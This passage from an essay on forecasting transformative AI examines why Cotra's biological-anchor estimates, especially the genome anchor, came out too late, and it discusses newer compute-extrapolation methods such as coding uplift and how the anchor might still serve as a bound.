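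Underestimating algorithmic progress had a much larger effect. Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative model, and Epoch AI summarises her assumption as a halving every two to three years. Algorithms for the most advanced models improved much faster, and Scott Alexander explains in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left for improvement.

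Over six years, the difference between improving by 30% a year and by 200% a year comes to a factor of

(3.0 / 1.3)^6 ≈ 150,

or 2.2 orders of magnitude. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also found that the choice of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast.

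### What the anchor is still useful for

Forecasters now have better evidence about how much computation a very capable AI needs, because they can extrapolate from existing systems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One uses the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and another uses AI companies' revenue.

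Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at these companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extrapolate to the level expected of an automated coder. For example, an increase from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 times counts as one doubling. None of the three methods requires an estimate of the information in a genome.

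Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If effective compute is growing by more than a factor of 10.7 a year, the delays are shorter than the table above shows.

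This forecast provides a rough test of the anchor. GPT-3 took about 3.1e23 FLOP to train in 2020. Seven years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring the largest training runs to the equivalent of

3.1e23 × 10.7^7 ≈ 5e30 FLOP

with 2020 algorithms. If a transformative model arrives at that point, Cotra's genome median was about 600 times too high.

No plausible conversion rate would correct an error that large. With α = 1, the parameter count would have to fall to about 1.25 million, or 1e7 bits at Cotra's rate, which is less than 0.2% of the genome. Shortening the horizon from five years to about three days would have the same effect. Alexander gives a separate reason to doubt the five-year horizon: most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. The horizon length is therefore a more likely source of the error than the conversion from DNA to parameters.

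The anchor may still help bound a forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method on these grounds while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Epoch AI similarly describes the date at which developers could train one huge model as a soft upper bound, since they might find a cheaper route first. The genome anchor can provide such a bound only if its optimistic assumption about a compact architecture is correct, or if an ordinary network needs only a small number of long examples.

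The second possibility is easier to investigate. If developers of a highly capable model recorded how many tasks of each length they used in training, researchers could compare the number of long tasks with the anchor's prediction of 2e9 to 2e10. A much smaller number would suggest that skills learned on short tasks transfer well to longer ones, or that evolution needed the genome's information mostly for things the model could learn in other ways.
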